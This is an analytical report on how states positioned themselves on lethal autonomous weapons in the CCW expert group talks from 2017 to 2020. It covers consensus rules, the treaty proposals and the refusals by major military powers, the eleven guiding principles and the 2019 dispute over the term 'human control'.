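# State positions on lethal autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks, 2017 to 2020

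## How the Geneva talks were organised and how they took decisions

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. From November 2017 governments discussed them in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 arms treaty. Some governments wanted a ban, some wanted rules short of a ban, and several major military powers wanted no new law. By the end of 2019 the governments had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, and 30 states had called for a ban. Treaty negotiations had not begun, partly because a single government can block nearly any decision in the CCW.

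### The convention and the vocabulary of the talks

The CCW bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen describe it in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* as an umbrella treaty, to which states attach a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The three original protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States later added two more, on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war. In 2020 the convention had 125 states parties, known in its documents as High Contracting Parties. They meet every year and hold a larger review conference every fifth year.

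Supporters of a ban on LAWS often cited the laser protocol of 1995. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. In *Report on Activities*, she pointed to the protocol as a ban that states had agreed pre-emptively, and as proof that a group of governmental experts can lead to a treaty. The precedent of landmines is less encouraging, because the CCW's amended mines protocol fell short of a ban and the states that wanted one negotiated a separate convention elsewhere.

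States never agreed on a definition of LAWS in these years, partly because some delegations thought that existing weapons were outside the subject of the talks, while others thought that LAWS already existed. An anti-tank artillery system that a delegation presented to the group in 2018 illustrates the difficulty. A person chooses the target area and fires. Each munition then scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, strikes if it detects a target and destroys itself if it does not. Nobody can call the munition back after firing. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

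Diplomats call selecting a target and attacking it the "critical functions". In the artillery example, the munition performs both within an area that a person chose. Many states wanted the law to require "meaningful human control", meaning enough human control over these functions, but they had not yet agreed how much was enough.

Everyone accepted that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Its main rules for an attacker are distinction (aiming only at military targets), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain) and precaution (taking feasible steps to spare civilians). Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a weapons review, a legal check of any new weapon.

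The talks might have produced a political declaration, which is a joint statement of commitments without legal force, or a legally binding instrument, which is a treaty or a new CCW protocol. A legally binding instrument can prohibit, regulate or do both, so a state that favours one is not necessarily a "ban supporter". This report uses that term for a state that Human Rights Watch counted as having called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

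### From informal meetings to a formal group

States first discussed the subject in the CCW at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, which could not commit any of them. The chairs wrote up the discussions "under their own responsibility", according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), and the conference only took note of their reports. To go further, states needed a body that could adopt its own text. The 2016 informal meeting agreed on recommendations for one, and the review conference followed them in December 2016 by creating the GGE. It gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017, twice the time of earlier years, and told it to report to the next annual meeting.

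The group had a cautious mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", taking into account all past, present and future proposals. The mandate did not authorise the group to negotiate a treaty.

All states parties belong to the group. States outside the convention, international organisations, campaigners and academics may also attend, but only states may submit working papers.

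| Year | Chair | Days agreed | Sessions held | Days met | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Amandeep Singh Gill (India) | 10 | 13–17 November | 5 | Yes |
| 2018 | Amandeep Singh Gill (India) | 10 | 9–13 April, 27–31 August | 10 | Yes |
| 2019 | Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski (North Macedonia) | 7 | 25–29 March, 20–21 August | 7 | Yes |
| 2020 | Jānis Kārkliņš (Latvia), then Gjorgjinski | 10 | 21–25 September | 5 | No |

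Over four years, states scheduled 37 days of talks and held 27. The first days were lost in 2017, when Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who presided over the CCW that year, cancelled the earlier session because states had not paid their dues. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. It paid its debt later in the year, and the group met in November, when Brazil called for a ban.

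### Gill's method

Gill worked by gathering material and putting off choices. For the 2017 session he wrote a three-page "food-for-thought" paper of broad questions about the technology, its military uses, and law and ethics. Sixteen delegations responded. He also invited experts to sit on panels, one for each of these three subjects and a last one spanning all of them. On the technology panel, Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind affirmed its support for a ban.

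Earlier meetings had stalled over how to define the weapons, so in 2018 Gill offered four approaches to describing them instead. One separated relevant characteristics from irrelevant ones, and another focused on which decisions people hand over to machines and who is accountable for those decisions. States did not agree on any of the four.

The "sunrise slide" had more success. Its first version marked four points in a weapon's life where people can exercise control: research and development; testing and certification; deployment, training and command; and use, including the chance to abort. Some delegations wanted more points, and by August the slide ran from political direction before development (point 0) to assessment after use (point 5). A line on the slide showed that national rules could cover all these stages, while international regulation might reach only some.

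The slide made agreement easier because a government that would not promise a human decision behind every attack could still point to human choices in design and testing. This was a drawback for states that cared about the critical functions, since only one of the slide's six points concerns the attack itself. Some delegations replied that spreading control over many stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every stage. That may be true, but Boulanin and colleagues found that states left open how control would work in practice at any of the points.

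Gill also presented a list of the words that delegations were using. It contained four verbs (such as "ensuring"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful" or "appropriate") and eight nouns (such as "control" or "judgment") to combine with "human". These make 192 possible phrases, and the group did not choose one.

### What consensus means in practice

The CCW has long worked by consensus, though its written rules provide little basis for the practice. The chapter on decision-making in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) is a single sentence that refers to an article of the convention. In a United Nations document for the 2001 review conference, the preparatory committee proposed a statement that states parties had always proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". Prizeman (2026) describes the same preference across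 UN disarmament talks, whatever the formal rules of a given body. States wrote the practice into the GGE's mandate for 2018, which required the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

A text has consensus when no state party objects to it, so a single state party can block it. Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, calls this "consensus-as-unanimity". Observers, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross or a state that has signed the convention but not ratified it, can speak but cannot block a text.

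A proposal has to pass this test more than once. The chair of the group drafts a report, and the delegations argue over it. In August 2018 they did so for two days and late into the evening. If a state objects to a sentence, the chair can soften it, drop it or present it as the view of some delegations. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) contains many sentences of this last kind, with phrases such as "some delegations" and "a view was also expressed". Gill attached a summary, written on his own responsibility, that covers much of the remaining discussion and is longer than the agreed report.

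The report then goes to the annual meeting of states parties, which decides whether the group will continue, for how many days and under which chair. Any state can object there too, even to something it accepted in the group.

The effect of an objection depends on whether there is an earlier text to fall back on. In November 2017 Rowland proposed a revised agenda for the annual meeting. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), there was no consensus on it, and the meeting adopted the earlier version. Two years later, opposition from two countries kept incendiary weapons off the agenda for 2020. The GGE's meetings had no such fallback. Up to 2019 states authorised them one year at a time, so a refusal to renew would have left the group with no meetings, which favoured whichever government cared least about the talks.

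### How ten days became seven

In August 2018 the group recommended ten days of meetings for 2019. Russia took part in that session and did not block the recommendation, although the group's report also includes an unattributed suggestion of "rationalizing the number of days".

The annual meeting opened on 21 November. On its second day Human Rights Watch (2018) noted that more than 80 country statements had referred to the need to continue the talks, that no state opposed this and that most states strongly preferred ten days. The meeting papers listed by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) include a budget "with LAWS 5 days", so the secretariat had at least costed a cut to five days. The meeting ended at 11:55 on Friday night with agreement on seven days of talks, five in March and two in August. In *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), the Campaign to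 Stop Killer Robots blamed Russia alone for the cut, and Boulanin and colleagues also attributed it to Russian insistence.

Russia's motive is harder to establish. The CCW was short of money and shorter meetings cost less, but cost alone would be a weak explanation, because many other contributors were content to pay for ten days.

Russia's position on substance better explains the cut to the talks. Like the United States, Russia did not want negotiations to start before the group had a working definition and a shared understanding of the problem. Klare reported in *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban* that, at the same meeting, Russia blocked the consensus needed for a negotiating mandate. A state that does not want a treaty has little to lose from shorter talks. This explanation is an inference from Russia's conduct, and the United States held much the same view of negotiations but,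 according to the Campaign, did not force the cut.

The other governments could not overrule Russia, and if they held out for ten days, they risked getting no mandate. They accepted seven days and added several days of informal consultations in 2019.

### The 2019 mandate and the year of the pandemic

In August 2019 the group left it to the annual meeting in November to decide how long its future meetings would be. States then agreed on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021, with the exact number to be decided later. They negotiated the final report behind closed doors, which Acheson called unprecedented. Delegates crowded into small rooms without interpreters while the plenary hall was empty, and several governments objected.

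Under the new mandate, the group was to make consensus recommendations on clarifying, considering and developing "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for these technologies. Acheson found this goal convoluted and ambiguous, and the ambiguity probably made it acceptable to everyone. A "framework" can include a treaty, or it can consist of existing law and advice on following it. States expressed both readings in September 2020. In its opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States proposed clarifications of IHL and good practices for reviews and accountability. Chile included the need for legally binding rules in its list of common ground.

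The annual meeting chose Kārkliņš, Latvia's ambassador, as chair for 2020 and planned sessions for June and August, but Covid-19 prevented both. Kārkliņš asked governments to write down how they understood the guiding principles, and drew up a paper on what their answers had in common. Gjorgjinski replaced him as chair before the September session and before the group discussed the paper.

States disagreed over how to meet. Bruun recounts in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that most states, including France and the United States, favoured online or hybrid meetings. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, citing unequal access to technology and time zone differences, and Russia wanted to postpone the meetings until delegates could attend in person. The group eventually settled on two five-day hybrid sessions.

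The first session of 2020 took place from 21 to 25 September at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. Distancing rules allowed one representative per delegation in the room, and others joined remotely, a first for the CCW. Russia stayed away. The second session, due from 2 to 6 November, did not go ahead as planned because of the pandemic.

Bruun suggests that some states, particularly Russia, may have exploited the arguments over format to halt the process. Russia's absence in September is some evidence for this. The objection to remote meetings is weaker evidence, because Pakistan and Venezuela, which both wanted a ban, also raised it.

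The group produced no report in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to UNODA's table of the group's reports. The session at which it would have finished one did not take place, and the annual meeting due to consider the report, planned for 11 to 13 November, was postponed to 2021.

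## What states proposed, and why the major military powers refused a treaty

By August 2018 delegations had put four options before the GGE: negotiate a legally binding instrument, issue a political declaration, apply existing law better, or take no further legal measures. The United Nations report of that year describes the options without naming their sponsors, and includes the view that they were "not necessarily mutually exclusive". A government could support a declaration now and a treaty later, but it could not support both a treaty and no further legal measures. Several of the governments that refused a treaty had the most advanced weapons programmes among the states taking part.

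### The case for a legally binding instrument

The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 125 mostly developing countries, asked for a treaty in a working paper that Venezuela submitted on its behalf in March 2018. The bloc wanted the treaty to contain "prohibitions and regulations". In April a group of African states asked for a treaty "at the earliest" and, as Wareham reported, added that weapons "not under human control should be banned".

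In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile turned these requests into a one-sentence proposed decision for the CCW's annual meeting. It would have created an open-ended group of experts to negotiate an instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". The sentence does not use the word "ban", but a duty to keep human control would outlaw any weapon that cannot meet it, so the practical difference may be small. The wording did make it easier to start negotiations, because negotiators would have to define "meaningful" but would not have to define an autonomous weapon first.

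The proposal's three sponsors had different concerns, according to *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Human Rights Watch's survey of statements by 97 countries. Austria thought the weapons could destabilise relations between states. Brazil had warned in 2013 that war would become trivial if fewer of the attacker's soldiers died, and that there might be nobody to hold accountable for unlawful killings. Chile argued that existing law was insufficient and cited the ban on blinding lasers.

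Calls for new law became more specific during 2018. Gill's account of the April session, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), mentions only prohibitions and restrictions "of the type already seen" in the CCW. His summary for the whole year adds two possible provisions, a comprehensive ban and a positive requirement of human control.

The number of states that wanted a treaty depends on whether bloc statements are counted. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) reported in November 2017 that a majority saw a legally binding instrument as the best option, and by the following August *New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018) described a "vast majority" that wanted to start negotiating in 2019. Yet the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots could name only 32 states that had individually asked for new law by May 2018, while 84 countries had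 attended the April session. The larger figure relies on the two blocs' statements, which the Campaign invited their members to confirm in national statements. The United States and Russia said that they would reject a negotiating mandate, and under the consensus practice either objection was enough to block it.

### Options short of a treaty

France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017 in which governments would affirm that humans should make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct, confidence-building measures, and a body to monitor relevant advances in technology could follow. Germany also suggested a mandate for 2019 that would have focused the group on "options for an Outcome Document", a phrase vague enough to include a declaration or something weaker.

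Some delegations accepted the Franco-German proposal for a non-binding declaration as a step towards a new protocol. Others doubted that a non-binding text would be enough, and Human Rights Watch later agreed, saying that such measures had value but were insufficient on their own. Supporters of a treaty had some reason to be suspicious of the proposal, since the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed both France and Germany among the opponents of new law. Russia opposed even a declaration.

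Delegations were less hostile to work on existing law. Some suggested that states compare how they conduct weapons reviews and compile good practices. Argentina submitted a paper on strengthening reviews, and Australia submitted one describing its own procedure.

Delegations and experts pointed out that reviews have limits. Article 36 gives no guidance on how to conduct one, and few states publish theirs, so outsiders cannot easily judge their quality. Some delegations worried that outside verification would interfere in national affairs. Knut Dörmann, the chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked when a change to an existing system should trigger a new review, and how reviewers should deal with behaviour that is hard to test. The treaty duty also binds only parties to Additional Protocol I, which the United States, Israel and India have not joined. Reviewers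 check a weapon against existing law, so better reviews could not settle whether that law was enough.

The last option rested on the view that international humanitarian law (IHL) was sufficient. Its supporters argued that IHL applied fully to lethal autonomous weapons systems and so did not need to be modernised or adapted. Other delegations replied that IHL applied but was insufficient.

### Who refused

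By Wareham's tally, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law at the April 2018 session. About two dozen states, mostly European, saw no need for it at that time. The Campaign's May list names only twelve opponents, those five plus Australia, Belgium, Germany, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Turkey, so most of the two dozen seem to have been waiting rather than refusing to negotiate.

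### The United States and the protection of civilians

The United States made the most detailed case against a ban. Its working paper for the April session, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), described five ways autonomy could spare civilians. Munitions can destroy or disable themselves if they miss. Software can search hours of drone video for civilians whom commanders would otherwise overlook. It can also estimate a planned strike's damage within minutes. Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate. Robots that scout ahead of soldiers or systems that intercept incoming rockets give troops time to think before they return fire.

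The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The United States concluded that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" the technology.

The bridge example shows the value of accuracy rather than autonomy, because a laser-guided bomb flies to a spot that a person has marked. Many of the paper's other examples, such as a fuze that disarms itself or a program that analyses video, do not select targets either. A few do come close to the disputed functions, such as a bomb under development that searches for, classifies and prioritises targets, and submunitions that find enemy tanks with their own sensors. The benefit of these weapons to civilians depends on whether the sensors and software identify targets correctly.

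Experts who addressed the group in 2018 treated that as an open question. Mary Cummings, a roboticist at Duke University, expected LAWS to discriminate far better than people if engineers solved the problems of computer perception. Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, pointed out that highly accurate deep-learning systems still make glaring errors with great confidence. He thought this was a reason to keep human judgment in the use of force.

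Supporters of a ban could also accept most of the American examples. Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control, which would still allow self-destructing ammunition and video analysis. The American objection is stronger if nobody can clearly separate prohibited weapons from permitted ones, because a ban might then discourage useful weapons that it permits. In 2018 the group had not made that distinction, so the concern had some basis, though it supports careful drafting as much as it supports having no treaty.

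The United States held to its argument, adding in a working paper (United States, 2019) that the technology could help investigate possible violations and automatically report unexploded ordnance. In September 2020 it proposed, in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), that the group catalogue ways of reducing risks to civilians, including automating target selection and engagement.

Its other main objection was timing. In August 2019 the United States and Russia both called a treaty "premature". The protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding lasers is an obvious counterexample. The United States wanted a shared understanding first, but Wareham argued that negotiations were the best place to settle differences over human control.

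### Russia and the weapons that do not exist

In November 2017 Russia announced that it would not adhere to any international ban, moratorium or regulation on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Defense One (2017), Russia considered the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion. It also maintained that existing law already covered any such weapons that might appear.

In a working paper for the April session, Russia (2018) wrote that existing systems with a high degree of automation or autonomy "should not be classified as LAWS". If no weapon in service can count as a sample of LAWS, then LAWS are always future weapons, and it is always too early to regulate them. Other delegations answered that LAWS already existed, or that the group could make progress without a definition.

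Russia nevertheless cited the performance of existing systems when arguing for their benefits. By 2019 it was arguing that highly automated weapons could reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, and so lower the risk to civilians. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian roboticist on the expert panel of April 2018, had described the choice as one between letting a human operator make a deadly mistake and using a smart weapon that causes far fewer casualties. His argument assumes that smart weapons do cause fewer casualties, which is the point in dispute.

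The war in Ukraine has since supplied some evidence, though it is less decisive than it looks. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako compared Russia's claims with its conduct there. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and casualties from them rose by 120 percent on the previous year. Mako concluded that Russia's semi-autonomous and AI-enhanced systems had weakened compliance with IHL. But operators steer some of the drones he describes through a fibre-optic cable and can call off an attack at any moment, and Russian forces used them to hunt civilians deliberately. This conduct is strong evidence against trusting a state's assurances about its own restraint, and it also counts against the view that human control is sufficient by itself. It does not show whether a machine choosing targets would do better or worse than a lawful human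 operator.

### Israel, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea

Israel asked delegations to weigh the weapons' military and humanitarian advantages alongside their risks. Australia, which was developing and testing autonomous weapons, took a similar position. Its foreign minister called a ban "premature" in March 2018, and the country argued that the technology had "distinct benefits" for avoiding civilian casualties. The replies to the American paper also apply to the Israeli and Australian arguments.

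The United Kingdom relied more on its definition of autonomy and on human control across a weapon's whole life, the subject of a paper it submitted in August 2018. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that can understand higher-level intent and choose its own course of action, a much stricter standard than being able to select and attack a target. Britain could therefore say it had no plans to build such a system and still develop weapons that many other states would call autonomous.

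South Korea was on the Campaign's list of opponents and was investing heavily in the field. Just before the April session, AI researchers called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre on military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. The researchers called off the boycott after the university's president said it had no intention of developing LAWS. That pledge did not bind the South Korean government, which still did not join the states asking for new law.

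### China's partial ban and India's caution

China appeared at first to be the only major military power that favoured a treaty. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the review conference of December 2016 supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the one for blinding lasers. It warned that the weapons would make wars easier to start and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. On 13 April 2018 China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Campaign asked for details, the delegation said the ban would not cover development or production.

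A definition in China's working paper for that session narrowed the proposal further. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, set out its five characteristics:

- lethality;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to terminate the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
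- evolution, meaning that it learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

Kania noted that a weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition. So would one that could distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met the definition, and such a weapon would already be illegal because the rule of distinction forbids indiscriminate attacks. The Chinese military's own dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" more broadly, to include systems that automatically pursue, distinguish and destroy targets. On the day China called for a ban, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

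Kania suspected that China wanted to pressure democratic rivals, whose publics care more about the issue, while keeping its own options open. This is plausible but hard to prove from public statements. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023), a peer-reviewed study, found "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of human control alongside its repeated support for a legal ban. According to Human Rights Watch, by 2020 China had not explicitly repeated its call for a new treaty. China kept much of the narrow definition, though, and in 2022 used similar features to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

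India is also hard to classify. The Campaign's lists of May 2018 include it neither among the states that wanted new law nor among those that opposed it. India was developing its own military AI while its ambassador, Gill, chaired the group. It feared that rules might legitimise the weapons and widen the technological gap between states. That fear could be a reason to support a complete ban or to resist any text at all. India did not call for a ban, and it thought negotiations premature.

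### Explaining the refusals

Military investment is the simplest explanation. Human Rights Watch listed China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as heavy investors in autonomous weapons, and also named Australia and Turkey as investors. All of these states except China were on the Campaign's list of opponents, and China supported a ban that would have restricted it very little. Kania gives a motive familiar from arms control, that a military will not give up a technology it expects its rivals to pursue.

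Investment does not explain every state's opposition to a treaty. Belgium and Sweden were also listed as opponents, but Human Rights Watch did not single out either as an investor. In July 2018, Belgium's parliament even endorsed a ban on the use of LAWS. Doubts about what a treaty would cover, or the wish to keep the major powers in the talks, probably mattered more to such states.

States had real doubts about how to define lethal autonomous weapons, but those doubts were also convenient for the major military powers. Britain, China and Russia each described the weapons in a way that left out most of what armies were building. If confusion had been the main obstacle, one would expect states to have tried harder to agree on the systems already in service.

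A sincere belief that existing law was sufficient fits the United States' refusal of a treaty better than Russia's. The United States offered work on weapons reviews, good practice and the application of international humanitarian law, as a government would if it believed the law was sound but needed better implementation. Russia resisted even a political declaration and a code of conduct. A state that merely thought existing law sufficient could have signed a non-binding restatement of it without giving up much.

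Some scholars of Russian foreign policy explain Russia's refusal by its wish to be treated as an equal of the other great powers, free from rules that others have written. They argue that strategy alone cannot explain it, because Russia lags behind the United States and China in AI and so should have welcomed limits on its rivals. In its 2018 paper, Russia objected to sorting weapons according to the "political preferences of a particular group of States", which fits the scholars' explanation. However, I would not put much weight on their strategic argument, because a state that is behind may want to stay free to catch up, or may doubt that its rivals would keep their promises. Concern for status may well have hardened Russia's position, but the investment explanation does not depend on it.

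### Where the positions stood in 2025 and 2026

States could also vote on the subject in the UN General Assembly, where no single government can block a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on LAWS in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

The United States voted for both of these resolutions. In November 2025 it voted against another, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved by 156 votes to 5. Russia voted against all three, and according to the Lieber Institute article, there was no sign in April 2026 that Russia would accept more than non-binding recommendations. China (2025) told the CCW's states parties that it had taken part constructively in the talks and pointed to its own proposals for regulating military AI.

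Austria, Brazil and Chile were still asking for negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper in which they and other states declared themselves ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the group's latest draft. Belgium, which the Campaign had counted as an opponent of new law in 2018, was now one of the sponsors.

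## The eleven guiding principles and the dispute over human control

While governments disagreed about a treaty, the chairs of the GGE collected statements that no government would oppose. The group listed ten in its August 2018 report as "possible guiding principles", and the states parties endorsed eleven in November 2019. The principles require people to remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, but not to control the weapons themselves. The group argued about that omission until three in the morning.

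### How ten possible principles became eleven

The group affirmed the ten principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", according to the United Nations report of the 2018 session. A government could therefore accept all ten and still call for a ban or oppose any new law.

The group stopped calling the guiding principles "possible" in 2019. The European Union's statement of 20 August, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), already welcomed agreement on "the 10 guiding principles". The group had probably dropped the word in March, at its only earlier formal session that year.

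The eleventh principle took longer to agree. In May 2019 Gjorgjinski circulated a draft that sorted new points of agreement under the ten existing principles. His June draft proposed some of those points as new principles, as he recalled in the United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). The European Union hoped for several additions, especially on how people and machines interact. In August the group agreed on one, inserted it as paragraph (c) and relettered the later paragraphs, but did not change the wording of the original ten.

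The annual meeting endorsed the full list by consensus in November, "after considerable debate" over its final report, according to LeGrone's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW*.

### What the principles contain

| Subject | Principle | Content in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Law | (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons, including any LAWS. |
| Law | (h) | States should consider how the technology could help them uphold IHL and other legal obligations. |
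| Responsibility | (b) | People must stay responsible for decisions on using weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. |
| Responsibility | (c) | Interaction between people and machines should ensure that weapons are used lawfully. Its form and extent depend on the weapon and the situation. |
| Responsibility | (d) | States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. |
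| Responsibility | (i) | Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human. |
| Reviews and safeguards | (e) | In line with their legal obligations, states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. |
| Reviews and safeguards | (f) | States should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons. |
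| Reviews and safeguards | (g) | States should assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment. |
| Limits on regulation | (j) | Talks and policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology or access to it. |
| Forum | (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework, and it seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. |

Richard Moyes complained in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that principle (a) was easy to agree on because no state had argued the opposite. (Article 36 is a British non-profit that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews.) He also objected that the list never mentions human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside armed conflict, for example by the police. The wording of principle (a) suited governments that considered IHL sufficient, but their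 opponents could cite the list's introduction, which acknowledges "potential challenges" to IHL from the new technology.

The strongest language concerns responsibility, which "must be retained", but responsibility is not the same as control. An officer who fires the anti-tank munition described earlier is responsible for the attack but cannot call the munition back. Moyes worried about a more serious case, in which an army authorises a weapon to act so freely that the commander is formally accountable for results he could not reasonably have foreseen or shaped.

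Principle (d) contains the words "human command and control", but they refer to the military hierarchy, and a weapon within a chain of command can still select its own targets. Principle (c) is closer to the dispute over human control because it links human involvement to lawful use. But that involvement "may take various forms" and can occur at "various stages" of a weapon's life, so a government can argue that careful design and testing are enough. Moyes considered (c) useful mainly as a placeholder for more substantial work.

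The principles on reviews and safeguards require little that is new. Principle (e) repeats the treaty duty to review weapons and is tied to each state's own obligations, so it does not extend that duty to states outside the treaty. Principle (f) could apply to almost any modern weapon. Moyes saw more promise in (g) because it does not depend on a particular treaty and might cover harms that build up over many attacks.

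Principle (h) is close to the American case that autonomy can protect civilians. Moyes attributed the principle mainly to the United States and disputed its premise, arguing that a commander can always comply with the law by not attacking. That is legally correct, but it answers only part of the American argument, because civilians also die in lawful attacks and a more accurate weapon might reduce those deaths. Principle (h) is still one-sided, because it presents a possible benefit as something to look for, while the list has no matching principle on weapons that would make compliance harder.

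Principle (j) addressed a fear that regulation would hold back civilian technology. Moyes pointed out that the ban on blinding lasers had no such effect, and a treaty on weapons would be very unlikely to prohibit sensors and computers by accident. He took the reference to "access" more seriously, because states might restrict exports of technology with both civilian and military uses.

Under principle (k), the CCW is "an" appropriate framework, and the indefinite article leaves room for others. The wording still favoured states that were content with the consensus practice, because it gave them an agreed text to cite whenever anyone proposed negotiating elsewhere.

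### The August 2019 session

The group met on 20 and 21 August to finish its report. Gjorgjinski had circulated drafts on 9 and 19 August, and more followed during the session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which supports a ban. Ray Acheson, who works there, wrote the most detailed account of the session.

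The last meeting ended at 03:08 on Thursday 22 August. According to Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every reference to human control and especially did not want the term in the new guiding principle. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore the term but failed.

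Acheson also described unequal treatment of the delegations. The secretariat projected the draft on a screen and tracked the edits when Russia wanted to change words in every paragraph. But Ireland and South Africa got no real answer when they asked why a passage on gender and racial bias in data had been removed, although nobody had objected to it. The passage reappears in Gjorgjinski's own summary, which did not need anyone's consent.

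Critics also objected to legal weapons reviews, but the chair kept them in the text because they had wide support. Human control was dropped from the text despite also having wide support. Acheson saw this as a bias towards western and militarily powerful states. Another possible explanation is the consensus practice, under which the outcome depends on how long objectors hold out. The critics of human control held out, whereas those who opposed weapons reviews presumably gave way.

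Other sources confirm parts of this account. Gjorgjinski's summary does not name any states, but it records that "many" thought meaningful human control was necessary to comply with the law. "Some delegations" doubted that the term was a useful focus, noting that people interpreted it differently and that problems could arise "even when there was full human control".

The United States' position is the best documented. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin (2020), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote that the American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase, and that Brazil and Costa Rica criticised the decision. The United States preferred "human judgement", the term in its military directive on autonomous weapons.

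The yearbook describes a different late-night dispute, in which the Russian delegation repeatedly asserted that autonomy is not a key characteristic of LAWS. This is consistent with Acheson's account but does not confirm it.

The British role is less clear. The United Kingdom was among the states that had offered other terms, such as "human supervision" or "human authority", as a compromise. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) does not list it among the speakers in the final debate on the conclusions, but that list is incomplete, and Britain had spoken on the conclusions earlier the same day.

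France's position is the hardest to establish. On the first day of the session, the European Union, speaking for its members, which then included France and Britain, called for a common understanding of "the necessary extent and type of human control". Acheson noted that the French armed forces minister had also used the term favourably that year. France may have been willing to discuss human control but unwilling to put it into a principle before anyone had defined it. This explanation would reconcile the sources, but none of them confirms it.

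Acheson's claim that the term left the draft early also needs some qualification, because on 20 August the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) welcomed a new reference to human control in the draft recommendations. The term had therefore returned in at least one place, though the final text omitted it.

In 2019, supporters of "human control" were trying to get the term into the agreed principles for the first time, so they had less to lose than the dispute suggests. The agreed part of the 2018 report had used the term only to describe what some delegations proposed. Gill's separate summary called human control a core concept.

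### Why the word mattered

The disagreement was partly about what the law already requires. Gill's 2018 summary includes the argument that although IHL does not mention human control, the duty to comply with IHL makes such control necessary. The United States rejected this inference in a September statement, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), saying that IHL "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such". In its view, attackers must obey the existing rules, whatever degree of control that takes.

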